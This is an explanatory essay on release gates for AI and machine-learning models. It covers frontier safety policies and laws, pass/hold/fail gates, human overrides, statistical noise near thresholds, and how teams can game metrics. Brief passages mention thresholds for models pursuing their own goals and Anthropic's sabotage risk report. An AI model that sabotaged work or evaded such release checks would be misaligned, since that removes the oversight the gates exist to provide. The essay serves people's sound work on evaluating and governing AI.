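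### Whether discretion weakens a commitment

Early company policies worked more like a gate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, surveyed such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed among their shared features a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the protections are ready. Critics worry that companies which rely on judgement will drop such commitments once they become expensive. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch called the 2025 version clearly better organised than the original, but complained that the sections on safeguards hardly mention how sure OpenAI must be that they work, and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

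The timing of Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite gives this worry some support. On 10 February, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own. On 24 February, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the obligation. Anthropic had by then voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which provided much of that explanation, but the new policy does not require the same for the next model.

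Williams and Freund see several drawbacks to dropping the implied pause. The old commitment made it embarrassing to deploy a model without adequate protections. A pause would also have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed governments or rivals to act. They doubt that Anthropic would have the same effect by reporting that the risk is unacceptably high and then justifying deployment. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in return.

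They still came to view the rewrite more favourably than they had at first. In their account, Anthropic had three options if it could not put the required protections in place. It could pause and fall behind its rivals. It could keep the promise on paper and use an escape clause, in place since 2024, that let it lower its protections if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. They also value the new risk reports, which cover models used only internally and explain why the company decided to go ahead.

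This defence is strongest if Anthropic would never have paused, and Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely. Even then, a promise that a company expects to break can influence its behaviour, because the company has to find a public excuse for breaking it. Anthropic now has to give reasons for going ahead, but it chooses the standard readers should use to judge them.

### What the law asks companies to explain

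Governments have begun to require parts of these policies by law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. They must also publish a summary of those assessments when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

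The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it must define the level of risk it will accept and explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's written justifications serve this purpose. OpenAI's framework covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

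None of the three sets a score that a model must reach, and all leave the release decision with the company. California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework, which makes a promise harder to abandon but also gives the company a reason to promise less. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for their legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current law.

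## The case for gates that block and people who release

Some teams let a gate reject candidates automatically and leave the harder decisions to people, because a single bad result can be enough to reject a candidate but no number of good results proves that it is ready. The bank can reject a fraud model that misses half of all frauds without holding a meeting, but it may well need one to decide on a model that catches more fraud overall and slightly less abroad. These gates usually have a third outcome besides pass and fail, a *hold*, which sends the candidate to a person.

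### When a gate should ask a person

A team can create a hold by setting two thresholds instead of one. *Analysis & Progressive Delivery*, a guide to the staged-release tool Argo Rollouts, gives an example in which a release continues if at least 90% of requests succeed and stops if fewer than 50% do. Any result in between pauses the release until someone resumes or aborts it.

That middle band is equally wide whether the tool has measured a hundred requests or a million. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a rule for AI agents in which the band narrows as evidence accumulates. An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so AgentAssay repeats each test and calculates a confidence interval for the true success rate. If the agent succeeds in a share *s* of *n* attempts, the ends of the interval are

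(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

Suppose the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts. After 50 attempts the lower end of the interval is about 79%, and after 100 it is about 83%, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 attempts at the same success rate, it is just over 85%, so the agent passes.

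AgentAssay can also compare a candidate with the previous version. The candidate then passes only if the test included enough attempts to detect a serious drop. This addresses a weakness in Spinnaker's canary judge, which can pass a bad version when it has too little data.

Bhardwaj's gate deploys the agent if every test passes, blocks it if any test fails, and requires manual review if the results are inconclusive. It also requires review if the tests cover too little of what the agent can do, for example because they never make it use some of its tools.

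*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a gate that an Italian consulting firm uses for AI systems that answer questions from a client's documents. The firm gives each metric one of three modes. A metric in "observe" mode appears in the report but cannot affect the decision. A failure in "review" mode sends the release candidate to a person, and a failure in "block" mode stops it. Some faults, such as leaking personal data, always block the candidate, even if someone has set the metric to "observe" by mistake.

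AGO never promotes a candidate when evidence is missing. It labels a case with no results "not evaluable", and one such case prevents automatic promotion. If the language model that grades the answers returns a malformed score, AGO sends the case to a person instead of counting it as zero. Other tools are less strict. Argo Rollouts has an optional timer. If the final tests are still running when it expires, Argo Rollouts marks them as successful and switches customers to the new version. Google's canary service returns a separate result when it cannot reach a verdict, but Davidovič and Beyer leave the response to the release tool.

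Metrics that depend on a language model's grades normally start in review mode at AGO. Before using one for blocking, the firm must compare the grades with human labels, preferably on at least 100 answers, and it must repeat the comparison if it changes the grading model. Zeloni and colleagues' own tests show why this comparison is needed. A cheap grader returned well-formed scores for all 1,200 answers, with plausible explanations. But given one answer that the documents supported and one that they didn't, it would have scored the supported answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger model reached 78%.

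### One gate over 38 runs

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) follows a three-outcome gate through four weeks of development on a marketing analytics assistant that the company had not yet released to customers. Each time developers merged new code, the gate ran a set of test conversations, which grew from 59 to 133 over the study. The gate evaluated the assistant 38 times across more than 20 internal releases.

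| Metric | Threshold to promote | Rejection line | Results over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | at least 80% | below 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Research follow-ups that kept the context | at least 90% | below 63% | 100% |
| Response time, excluding the slowest 5% | under 15 seconds | unclear | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | below 66.5% | 96–100% |
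| Answers with sources, where needed | at least 80% | below 56% | 50–100% |

The gate promotes a build that meets all five thresholds, rejects a build if any metric falls below 70% of its threshold, and holds the rest. Maiorano calls a rejection a rollback, even though the build has not reached customers. The published pseudocode applies the 70% rule to response time as if slower were better, so it would reject the fastest builds. The gate in use evidently worked differently, because it promoted a build with an eight-second response time.

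The gate promoted 36 builds and rejected two. Both rejections came at the start, when only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. The gate never held a build, so the study can't show whether people would have made good decisions about doubtful builds.

AgentAssay's rule would have sent more decisions to people, because it also treats narrow passes as doubtful. Nine of Maiorano's runs scored 96% on safety, one point above the threshold, and the gate promoted all nine. None of those runs had more than 106 tests of any kind. Even with 106 safety tests, a 95% interval around a score of 96% would extend down to about 90%, so AgentAssay's rule would have called all nine inconclusive. Maiorano's gate holds only failures, and some of those failures aren't narrow. For example, it would hold, rather than reject, an assistant that left out two in every five of the sources it needed.

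Maiorano's approach makes more sense where the threshold already includes a safety margin. Before the study, the assistant completed about 92–95% of tasks, so a build that only just reached 80% would have been unusual. The average safety score, 97.1%, was much closer to its threshold. How far to trust such a score depends on sampling error, and holding builds that score close to the threshold, on either side, takes that error into account.

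Maiorano also recalculated the decisions with some of the metrics removed (an ablation). Without the metric for sources, the gate would have promoted both rejected builds. Removing the safety metric changed nothing. This identifies the metric that caused the rejections, but it isn't independent evidence that the builds were bad, because the analysis uses the same metric to count them as severe failures. Similarly, no build that the gate promoted led to a later rejection, but the gate was the only check.

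Maiorano compared the gate with human judgement on 60 test cases, 20 that the automatic checks had failed and 40 that they had passed. Two people rated the responses without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with each other on 83% of cases, while one agreed with the gate on 67% and the other on 63%. These percentages overstate the agreement, because raters who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.36 between the two raters, and 0.17 and 0.00 between each rater and the gate.

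The agreement figures imply that one rater rejected 12 responses, six of the 20 that failed the gate and six of the 40 that passed. The other rejected two of the failures and four of the passes, 10% of each group, so the gate's verdict did not predict that rater's decisions.

Much of the disagreement arose from problems that a person reading the text couldn't see. Sixteen of the 20 failures were responses that took too long, and the other four had faults in how the system had routed or measured the request. A language model that graded the same cases also rejected nine of the 40 passes, for faults such as invented product features and cut-off answers. People and gates can therefore catch different faults, which is a reason to use both. But Maiorano compared verdicts on single responses and didn't ask the raters whether to release a build. The study also covers only one system at one company,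 and its thresholds came from earlier tests of the same system.

### Who can overrule the gate

The strictest rule lets people stop a candidate that has passed but not release one that has failed. Bhardwaj's gate and Argo Rollouts come close to this, since both leave inconclusive results to a person but stop automatically after a failure. A looser rule lets people overrule the gate in either direction if they write down their reasons. A compromise requires a second person or body to agree before a failed candidate can be released. Anthropic uses a version of this safeguard by requiring its board and trust to approve decisions that rely on marginal risk.

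Suppose a gate stops 80% of bad candidates and 10% of good ones. Two reviewers, judging independently of the gate and of each other, each stop 50% of the bad candidates and 10% of the good ones.

| Rule | Bad candidates released | Good candidates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The gate decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| The reviewer can stop a pass but not release a failure | 10% | 19% |
| The reviewer can overrule either result | 50% | 10% |
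| The reviewer can stop a pass; both reviewers must agree to release a failure | 30% | 11% |

The one-sided rule halves the number of bad releases but nearly doubles the number of good candidates blocked. If one candidate in ten is bad, then for every 1,000 candidates the rule prevents ten false passes and adds 81 false blocks. That is worthwhile only if a false pass does more than about eight times as much harm as a false block. This may well be true of a model whose weights the company is about to publish, but it is less likely for the bank's weekly update.

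Letting this reviewer overrule every gate decision is a bad idea, because the final decision is then only as good as the reviewer. But a reviewer who stopped 95% of bad candidates and only 5% of good ones would do better than the gate on both counts. The choice depends on whether people judge better than the rule, and experiments on overrides can help answer that. Monitoring committees in clinical trials face a similar choice when they decide how strictly to follow a stopping boundary.

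A one-sided rule also works badly in emergencies. For example, the bank's current model may have fallen below the threshold while the gate blocks a candidate that is better but still falls short. Requiring a second signature would let the bank release that candidate without allowing an eager project manager to approve it alone. Requiring written reasons is a weaker protection, because someone who wants to launch can usually find a reason, but it lets an auditor check later how the overrides turned out.

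### Error budgets

Software companies also use a gate based on the service's recent record instead of the candidate. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, set a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. The *error budget* is the share of requests allowed to fail, here 0.1%. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, a sample policy from Google, describes a service that receives a million requests in four weeks and so has a budget of 1,000 errors.

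Releases continue as normal while the service meets its target. Once it has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks, the policy requires the team to stop all changes, except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults, until the service is back within its target. The chief technology officer settles any disagreement about the calculation or what it requires.

Teams with an error budget also benefit from releasing carefully. Suppose ordinary faults use up half of the 1,000 errors, and a new version fails 20% of requests. At full traffic, the new version would use up the other half in about an hour and 40 minutes. In a canary release with 5% of traffic, that would take about a day and a half, giving the team much more time to notice the problem.

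Not every policy freezes releases as soon as the budget runs out. In one that Google Cloud describes, automatic alerts first warn the reliability engineers, who ask the developers for help if they need it. The engineers block releases if the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the cause.

However, Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing new features during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up and almost inevitably lead to a series of broken releases. Thurgood's policy reduces this risk by moving developers to reliability work when their own code or procedures caused the problem.

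The bank could set an error budget for legitimate payments that its fraud model wrongly declines. But it would have to treat retraining as an urgent repair, since a release freeze would otherwise keep the faulty model in place. A budget for missed fraud would work less well, because customers may take weeks to report it and the bank would keep releasing models in the meantime.

### Holds that become a queue or a formality

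Engineers who favour full automation object that people either take too long to review held releases or approve them without much thought. Some toolmakers have removed the outcome between pass and fail. *Quality Gate condition*, a thread on the user forum for the code-checking tool SonarQube, quotes release notes saying that the tool dropped its "Warning" conditions as part of removing "a number of confusing options". According to SonarSource's *Introduction to quality gates*, code now either passes or fails.

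A cautious gate can create a queue of releases waiting for human approval. Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 attempts per test for routine use. Under the interval rule with an 85% threshold, an agent would pass a 30-attempt test only if every attempt succeeded, and 22 to 29 successes would be inconclusive. An agent whose true success rate is 95% would therefore need a person's approval about four times out of five.

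Zeloni and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off in a simulation. Their gate estimates the probability that a candidate's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the current model's. On the stricter of two settings, it holds the candidate if that probability reaches 40% and blocks it at 80%. They compared the gate with a simple rule that releases any candidate whose measured pass rate is no more than three points lower. With 200 test cases, the results were as follows.

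| True change in pass rate | Simple rule releases | AGO releases | AGO holds | AGO blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| No change | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

AGO automatically releases fewer of the worse candidates than the simple rule does, but it also automatically blocks fewer of them and leaves the rest to people. If reviewers approved every held candidate, the team would release 64% of the worse candidates, more than twice as many as under the simple rule. To do better than the simple rule, reviewers have to reject at least 83% of the worse candidates that reach them. The simulation doesn't include reviewers, so it can't show whether they would.

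The best reply to the objection is to collect more evidence before asking a person to decide. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with three one-hour runs. The canary ends immediately if a run scores below the lower threshold. Otherwise it continues, and only the last run has to reach the higher threshold. No person is involved in these decisions. But more evidence can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that 100 attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost $25,000–75,000 for agents built on frontier models.

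Teams can also narrow the middle band. OpsMx's *Canary threshold calibration*, a guide from a release software vendor, recommends choosing the two thresholds so that the system makes most decisions automatically with as few mistakes as possible. For the remaining cases, the team needs to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the system blocks held models after two days, a busy reviewer will delay some good ones, but releasing them by default would let models ship without review.

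The queue for human sign-off matters less at a frontier company with only a few releases a year. Sign-off can still become a formality there, because a committee that expects to approve every launch can spend weeks on a review without seriously considering saying no.

### Metrics that block the wrong candidate

Defenders of human judgement object that a blocking metric can still rule out a candidate before people weigh its strengths, even if those strengths matter more than the failure. They also object that the metric gives developers a reason to raise its score instead of improving the model.

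*Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of an assistant that answers business questions from a company's data, with 150 runs of each. The faster version gave up early in 73% of runs and used real data in only 21%. The slower version never gave up early and used real data in 73%, but it made implausible numerical claims in 16 runs, against three for the faster one, partly because it attempted more answers. A gate that allowed no increase in implausible numerical claims would have blocked the more useful assistant.

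The opposite mistake is also possible. In 30 runs on finance questions, the slower version always gave a complete and plausible answer, so a check of the final answers alone would have passed all 30. But in 27 runs it skipped the breakdown that the company's experts considered necessary to explain the result.

Kolli and colleagues respond by using their scores as evidence for people to consider. They recommend checking thresholds against expert reviews before using those thresholds to block a release. They also report "unknown" results separately, so that readers can see how many cases the test couldn't judge, even when the pass rate is high. AGO's modes allow a similar approach. A team can observe a new metric for a few months, then use it to request reviews, and use it to block candidates only once it has proved reliable.

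This answers much of the objection, but only if the list of blocking metrics stays short. Leaks of customers' personal data belong on the list, because few people would want a committee to debate whether to allow them. Usefulness, tone and small losses on one group of questions are better left to review because they are harder to settle in advance. A team that never looks at its blocked candidates won't learn that it has put a metric on the wrong list. A team with a one-sided rule could check a sample of them for such mistakes, even if its reviewers couldn't release them. AGO's consultants review every case that the gate doesn't promote.

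## How reliable a score near the threshold is

A candidate model that scores just below a threshold may be better than one that scores just above it. A test contains only some of the questions that users might ask, so a model's score depends partly on which questions the test includes. A language model may also get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. An organisation can estimate how much chance affects the score, and can reduce the effect with more questions and repeated attempts. This extra testing doesn't help if the score depends on how the testers ran the test, or if no score corresponds to the standard that the organisation cares about.

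### How often luck decides

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, and testers count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average result is *p*, and the variance of a single result is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

Variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct answers to *n* questions has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). The pass rate is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one, is the square root of what remains:

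√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Maiorano's gate for the marketing assistant required a task success rate of 80%, and its largest test set had 133 conversations. If those conversations are independent and the assistant's true success rate is 82%, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/133), or 3.3 percentage points. The true rate is less than one standard error above the threshold, so the assistant would often score below 80%. It needs at least 107 successes out of 133 to pass, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of that for different true rates.

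| True success rate | Passes with 133 questions | Passes with 2,500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 78% | 29% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 50% | 51% |
| 82% | 72% | 99.5% |
| 85% | 94% | over 99.9% |

With 133 questions, the gate blocks the 82% model 28% of the time and passes the 78% model 29% of the time. With 2,500 questions, each mistake happens less than 1% of the time. But a model exactly at the threshold still has about an even chance of passing, however long the test is. A longer test only narrows the range of accuracies around the threshold where the result depends largely on luck, and halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

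These mistakes may do little harm. A fraud classifier that catches 79% of frauds is nearly as useful to a bank as one that catches 80%. The rule for weighing a false pass against a false block counts every bad candidate as equally bad, so it overstates the harm done by one that narrowly misses the standard. Noise matters more when a small difference in score can come with a large difference in harm, or when the test is so short that clearly bad models also get through, as the 75% model in the table does one time in eleven.

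### Several gates at once

Most gates check more than one metric. If a good model passes each of five independent checks 95% of the time, it passes all five only 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time, so the gate blocks it 23% of the time. With ten checks, the gate blocks it 40% of the time. Metrics are usually somewhat correlated, which lowers these rates. If the five checks always passed or failed together, the gate would block the good model only 5% of the time.

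The additional checks do little to stop a candidate with a single fault. Suppose a model falls short on one metric but is good on the other four. If it has a 29% chance of passing the first and a 95% chance of passing each of the others, its chance of passing the whole gate is 0.29 × 0.95⁴, or about 24%. The additional checks therefore mostly block good models.

False blocks fall back to 5% only if a good model passes each check 99% of the time. A team can reach that rate by lowering the thresholds, which lets through more bad models, or by lengthening the tests. With 133 questions and an 80% threshold, a model needs a true rate of about 85% to pass 95% of the time and about 87% to pass 99%. A team that expects candidates to reach about 87% can keep its thresholds.

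### Getting more out of a test

When a gate compares a candidate with the current model, the easiest improvement is to give both models the same questions and compare their results question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in noise, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. In the bank's weekly test, the candidate caught 8,471 of 10,000 frauds and the current model caught 8,460, a difference of 0.11 points. If the two sets of frauds were separate samples, the standard error of that difference would be 0.51 points. If both models instead scored the same frauds and disagreed on 331 of them, with the candidate right on 171 and the current model right on 160, the standard error would be about √331/10,000, or 0.18 points.

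Even the paired test can't distinguish these two models, since the 95% interval for their difference runs from about −0.25 to +0.47 points. However, the candidate's 12-point fall on payments abroad is more than four times the standard error, even with only 500 such frauds and no pairing.

Miller also provides a formula for how many questions a paired test needs. To detect a true difference of three points 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer needs about 969 questions under fairly favourable assumptions. These include scoring the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, which removes the random variation between attempts at the same question. If the developer instead samples one answer per question, and the answers vary as much as in Miller's other examples, the number rises to about 3,900. Sampling more answers per question lets a test detect smaller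 differences, but it can't remove the chance variation that comes from which questions the test contains. In a test with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

All these figures hold only if the questions are independent, and many tests contain groups of related ones. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a school mathematics test, are 250 problems translated into different languages. A model that misunderstands a problem in English will probably misunderstand it in French. Miller's clustered standard errors, which allow for this, were 1.88 times the simple estimate on MGSM and 3.05 times on DROP, which has several questions about each passage of text.

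MGSM's 2,500 questions therefore give about as much information as 700 independent ones. If the long test in the table had the same structure, the gate would block the 82% model about 8% of the time and pass the 78% model about 10% of the time, instead of less than 1% for each. Writing variants of existing questions is an easy way to lengthen a test, but it adds less information than adding the same number of independent questions.

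Another remedy is to compare the threshold with the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the score itself. With 133 questions, the lower end of a 95% interval reaches 80% only if the model gets 115 right, a score of 86.5%. The 78% model then passes about 1% of the time instead of 29%, but the gate blocks the 82% model 89% of the time. This may suit a release that can't be undone, but it doesn't make the score more reliable, because one question still decides the outcome, at 115 correct answers instead of 107.

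A *sequential test* reduces the number of attempts needed by stopping once the results are clear enough for a decision. Suppose an agent's old version succeeded 90% of the time, and the team wants to know whether the new one has fallen to 80%. After each attempt, the program calculates how likely the results so far would be at 80%, divided by how likely they would be at 90%. Each success multiplies this ratio by 8/9, and each failure doubles it. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall, the program blocks the agent when the ratio reaches 18 and passes it when the ratio drops to about 0.105. A new version would therefore pass if its first twenty attempts all succeeded, or be blocked if its first five all failed.

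On average, this takes fewer than 60 attempts when the true rate is 80% or 90%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. Bhardwaj reports a larger saving of 78% in experiments with AI agents. The saving is smallest for agents whose true rate is between 80% and 90%, which are the hardest to classify. The limits have to account for the result being checked after every attempt, because a team that stopped as soon as an ordinary confidence interval looked favourable would make more mistakes than the interval implies.

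### Gates with a statistical guarantee

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built these calculations into a release gate. Continuous integration is the practice of automatically testing each change that developers submit, and they believed theirs was the first such system for machine learning. A team using ease.ml/ci writes down a condition, such as an accuracy above 80%, together with the error it will tolerate, the reliability it wants and the number of models it expects to test. The system then calculates how many labelled examples the team must provide:

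*n* = (ln *M* − ln *δ*)/(2*ε*²).

Here *ε* is the tolerated error in the accuracy, *δ* is the permitted chance of exceeding it, and *M* is the number of cases the guarantee has to cover. For a single model, *M* is 1. For 32 models, *M* is 32 if the developers never see the results. If they do see them, each result can influence the next model, and *M* is 2³², the number of possible sequences of 32 passes and failures. With 99.99% reliability, the formula gives these numbers of labels.

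| Use of the test set | Accurate to 5 points | Accurate to 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1,843 | 46,052 |
| 32 models, results hidden from developers | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| 32 models, results shown to developers | 6,279 | 156,956 |

These numbers are much larger than those from ordinary confidence intervals. A 95% interval of five points either side of 80% needs only about 246 questions. The numbers here are larger partly because the required reliability is much stricter and partly because the formula, Hoeffding's inequality, holds whatever the model's true accuracy is. Narrowing the margin from five points to one takes 25 times as many labels, while checking five conditions instead of one on a single model takes only 17% more, because the number of labels grows logarithmically with the number of conditions.

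Renggli and colleagues considered it practical to collect 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 models, since two to four engineers could produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. That pace might work for simple images, but checking a chatbot's legal advice takes much longer. Agents are expensive to run even before anyone checks their answers. At Bhardwaj's estimate of $5–15 per complex run on a frontier model, 6,279 runs would cost roughly $31,000–94,000.

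Like a paired test, the system needs fewer labels because people label only the examples on which the old and new models disagree. If the models disagree on at most 10% of examples, a comparison accurate to within one point takes 2,188 labels for each new model, or about three hours' work at five seconds a label. In a trial on eight successive models from a competition to detect emotions in messages, the basic formula required 44,268 labelled examples for an accuracy of two points. With this approach, the competition's 5,509 were enough. The developer would have wanted the last model accepted, but the gate kept the one before it, which was consistent with the models' accuracy on the test data.

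Both ease.ml/ci and Bhardwaj's later system calculate how much evidence a verdict requires. When the evidence isn't enough to decide whether a condition is met, ease.ml/ci marks it "Unknown" and then converts that into a pass or a failure, depending on whether the team chose beforehand to avoid false passes or false blocks. Bhardwaj's system leaves the result inconclusive and refers the candidate to a human reviewer, who decides what to do.

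The guarantee covers only sampling error. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that ease.ml/ci can't detect when the data in use have drifted from the test data. A bank could know to within a percentage point how well its model catches last year's frauds and still know little about how well it catches this month's.

### When the set-up changes the score

For current frontier models, the choice of test software can matter far more than sampling error. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with a provider adapter. The standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the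 model can build on earlier work.

The amount of reasoning that testers allowed also affected the score, but only in the standard set-up. There, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% and 98.6%. A gate with an 80% threshold would have blocked the model at both levels of effort in the standard set-up and passed it at both with the adapter. Testing on more games would have made each score more precise, but would not have narrowed the gap between the set-ups.

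The gap remained when OpenAI released an updated model in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in the one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Published results can also change after a decision. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the September launch.

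The right set-up depends on the purpose of the test. A company deciding whether a model is good enough for customers should test it with the software those customers will use, while a company looking for dangerous abilities should use the set-up that gets the most out of the model. A gate therefore needs to specify the set-up as well as the threshold. But a set-up chosen for one model can handicap the next, as the standard set-up does if a model depends on reasoning that the software discards. Someone then has to decide whether to change the set-up, and that decision can matter more than the threshold.

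Whether a model passes the threshold can also depend on how success is defined. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On single tries, the five best models answered 96–98% correctly. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%.

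With a threshold of 95%, all five would pass on the first measure and fail on the second. Both results can be true because a model that is right on 97% of independent attempts is right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The first measure may be enough for a person who checks each answer, but a company that lets an agent process invoices overnight should care more about the second.

Neither figure measures the failure rate that users will see. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and 73% of the remaining errors involved visual perception. Most users' requests aren't selected because a model failed on them before, and many don't include a picture. The standard error only describes how much the score would vary if the researchers wrote more questions in the same way.

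### When no score marks the threshold

A different difficulty arises when a capability threshold is defined in words, without a score. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is a model that could replace the scarce expertise needed to develop a new biological weapon. The policy gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes which, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. It doesn't name a test or a score that such a model would reach.

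Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of a set of questions about laboratory methods. With a million questions, Anthropic would know that figure almost exactly. To decide whether the model has reached the threshold, Anthropic would still have to judge whether the questions cover the knowledge the specialist provides, whether a model that answers questions can also guide months of practical work, and whether the team could manage the rest alone. A smaller standard error would not make any of these judgements more certain.

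Anthropic's threshold for automated research is closer to a measurement, but it has the same gap. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company could calculate the cost, but to find out whether the model could replace everyone, it would have to try it or extrapolate from smaller tasks. A model can also cross the threshold by doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so the decision can rest on a forecast.

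A company can set a proxy score low enough to give early warning, as OpenAI does with its indicative thresholds. Anthropic suggests that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that call for less demanding protections. Staff could then measure models against the proxy and apply the statistical methods above. But people would still have to decide how far below the real danger to set it, and if they set it too low, every new model would cross it and it would soon stop being useful as a warning.

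Anthropic acknowledges that organisations may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Two careful groups could therefore read the same results and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. That disagreement is also a measurement error, but unlike the error in a pass rate, it has no standard formula for calculating it.

### Whether people remove the cliff

Supporters of sign-off point out that a committee wouldn't treat scores of 79.7% and 80.5% very differently. This is an advantage if the committee has other evidence. It can check the failed questions for wrong answer keys and give little weight to a difference well within the noise. It can also choose a middle option, such as releasing the model to fewer customers.

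If the committee has only the score, however, it still has to apply some threshold, and nobody outside the committee knows what it is. The threshold may also change from one meeting to the next. Suppose it averages 80% but typically varies by three points, depending on who attends and how much they want to launch. With 133 questions, this variation combines with the standard error of 3.3 points to give about 4.5 points. The chance of rejecting the 82% model then rises from 28% to about 33%, and the chance of accepting the 78% model rises by a similar amount.

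Thresholds defined in words can also impose obligations abruptly. Anthropic's risk reports must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed each relevant threshold, and if it believes it has crossed the one for automated research, outside review can become compulsory. That obligation begins on the day the company decides the threshold's wording applies, even though the evidence may have built up gradually.

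An organisation could test what score its committee requires for release by showing members invented candidates that differ only in their scores, including a few repeats, and recording which ones they would release. If the answers changed at roughly the same score each time, the organisation could adopt that score as a threshold and keep the committee for cases with other evidence. If members gave different answers to the repeats, the organisation could use those differences to estimate how much noise the committee adds.

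## What happens to a metric once release depends on it

The calculations about noise assume that nobody is trying to get a particular result. Once a release depends on a score, the team building the candidate model has a reason to raise that score whether or not the model improves. People usually call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The team doesn't have to be dishonest for this to happen. When it retrains a model after a narrow failure, or drops a test question that looks unfair, it may believe it is only fixing a problem.

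A metric can fail in several ways once release depends on it. A team can retry until a model passes, pick the luckiest of many candidates, train towards the test, train on the test's own questions, or change the test or its threshold. A remedy for one of these may not prevent another.

### Retries and lucky winners

Suppose a substandard model has a 28% chance of passing a single run, much like the 78% model on the 133-question test. If the runs are independent, its chance of passing at least one of five is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%. With ten runs, that rises to 96%.

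Real retries are usually correlated, because a question set that was hard on the first run is still hard when the team reuses it. A model that always gives the same answers gets the same score on all five attempts, so its chance of passing stays at 28%. If half of the variance in the score comes from the choice of questions and half from random differences between attempts, the chance of at least one pass in five is about 61%.

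The harm comes from counting only the best run. If the team instead averages five runs on fresh questions, it effectively has a single 665-question test. The 78% model then reaches 80% only about 11% of the time, while an 82% model reaches it about 92% of the time. A gate can therefore allow retries safely if every run counts toward the final score.

When a model must stay below a capability threshold to be released, repeating the test makes the decision more cautious. If a dangerous ability shows up in 28% of runs, five independent runs reveal it at least once 81% of the time, so testers should report the highest score. But a developer that wants to release the model has a reason to run the test only once.

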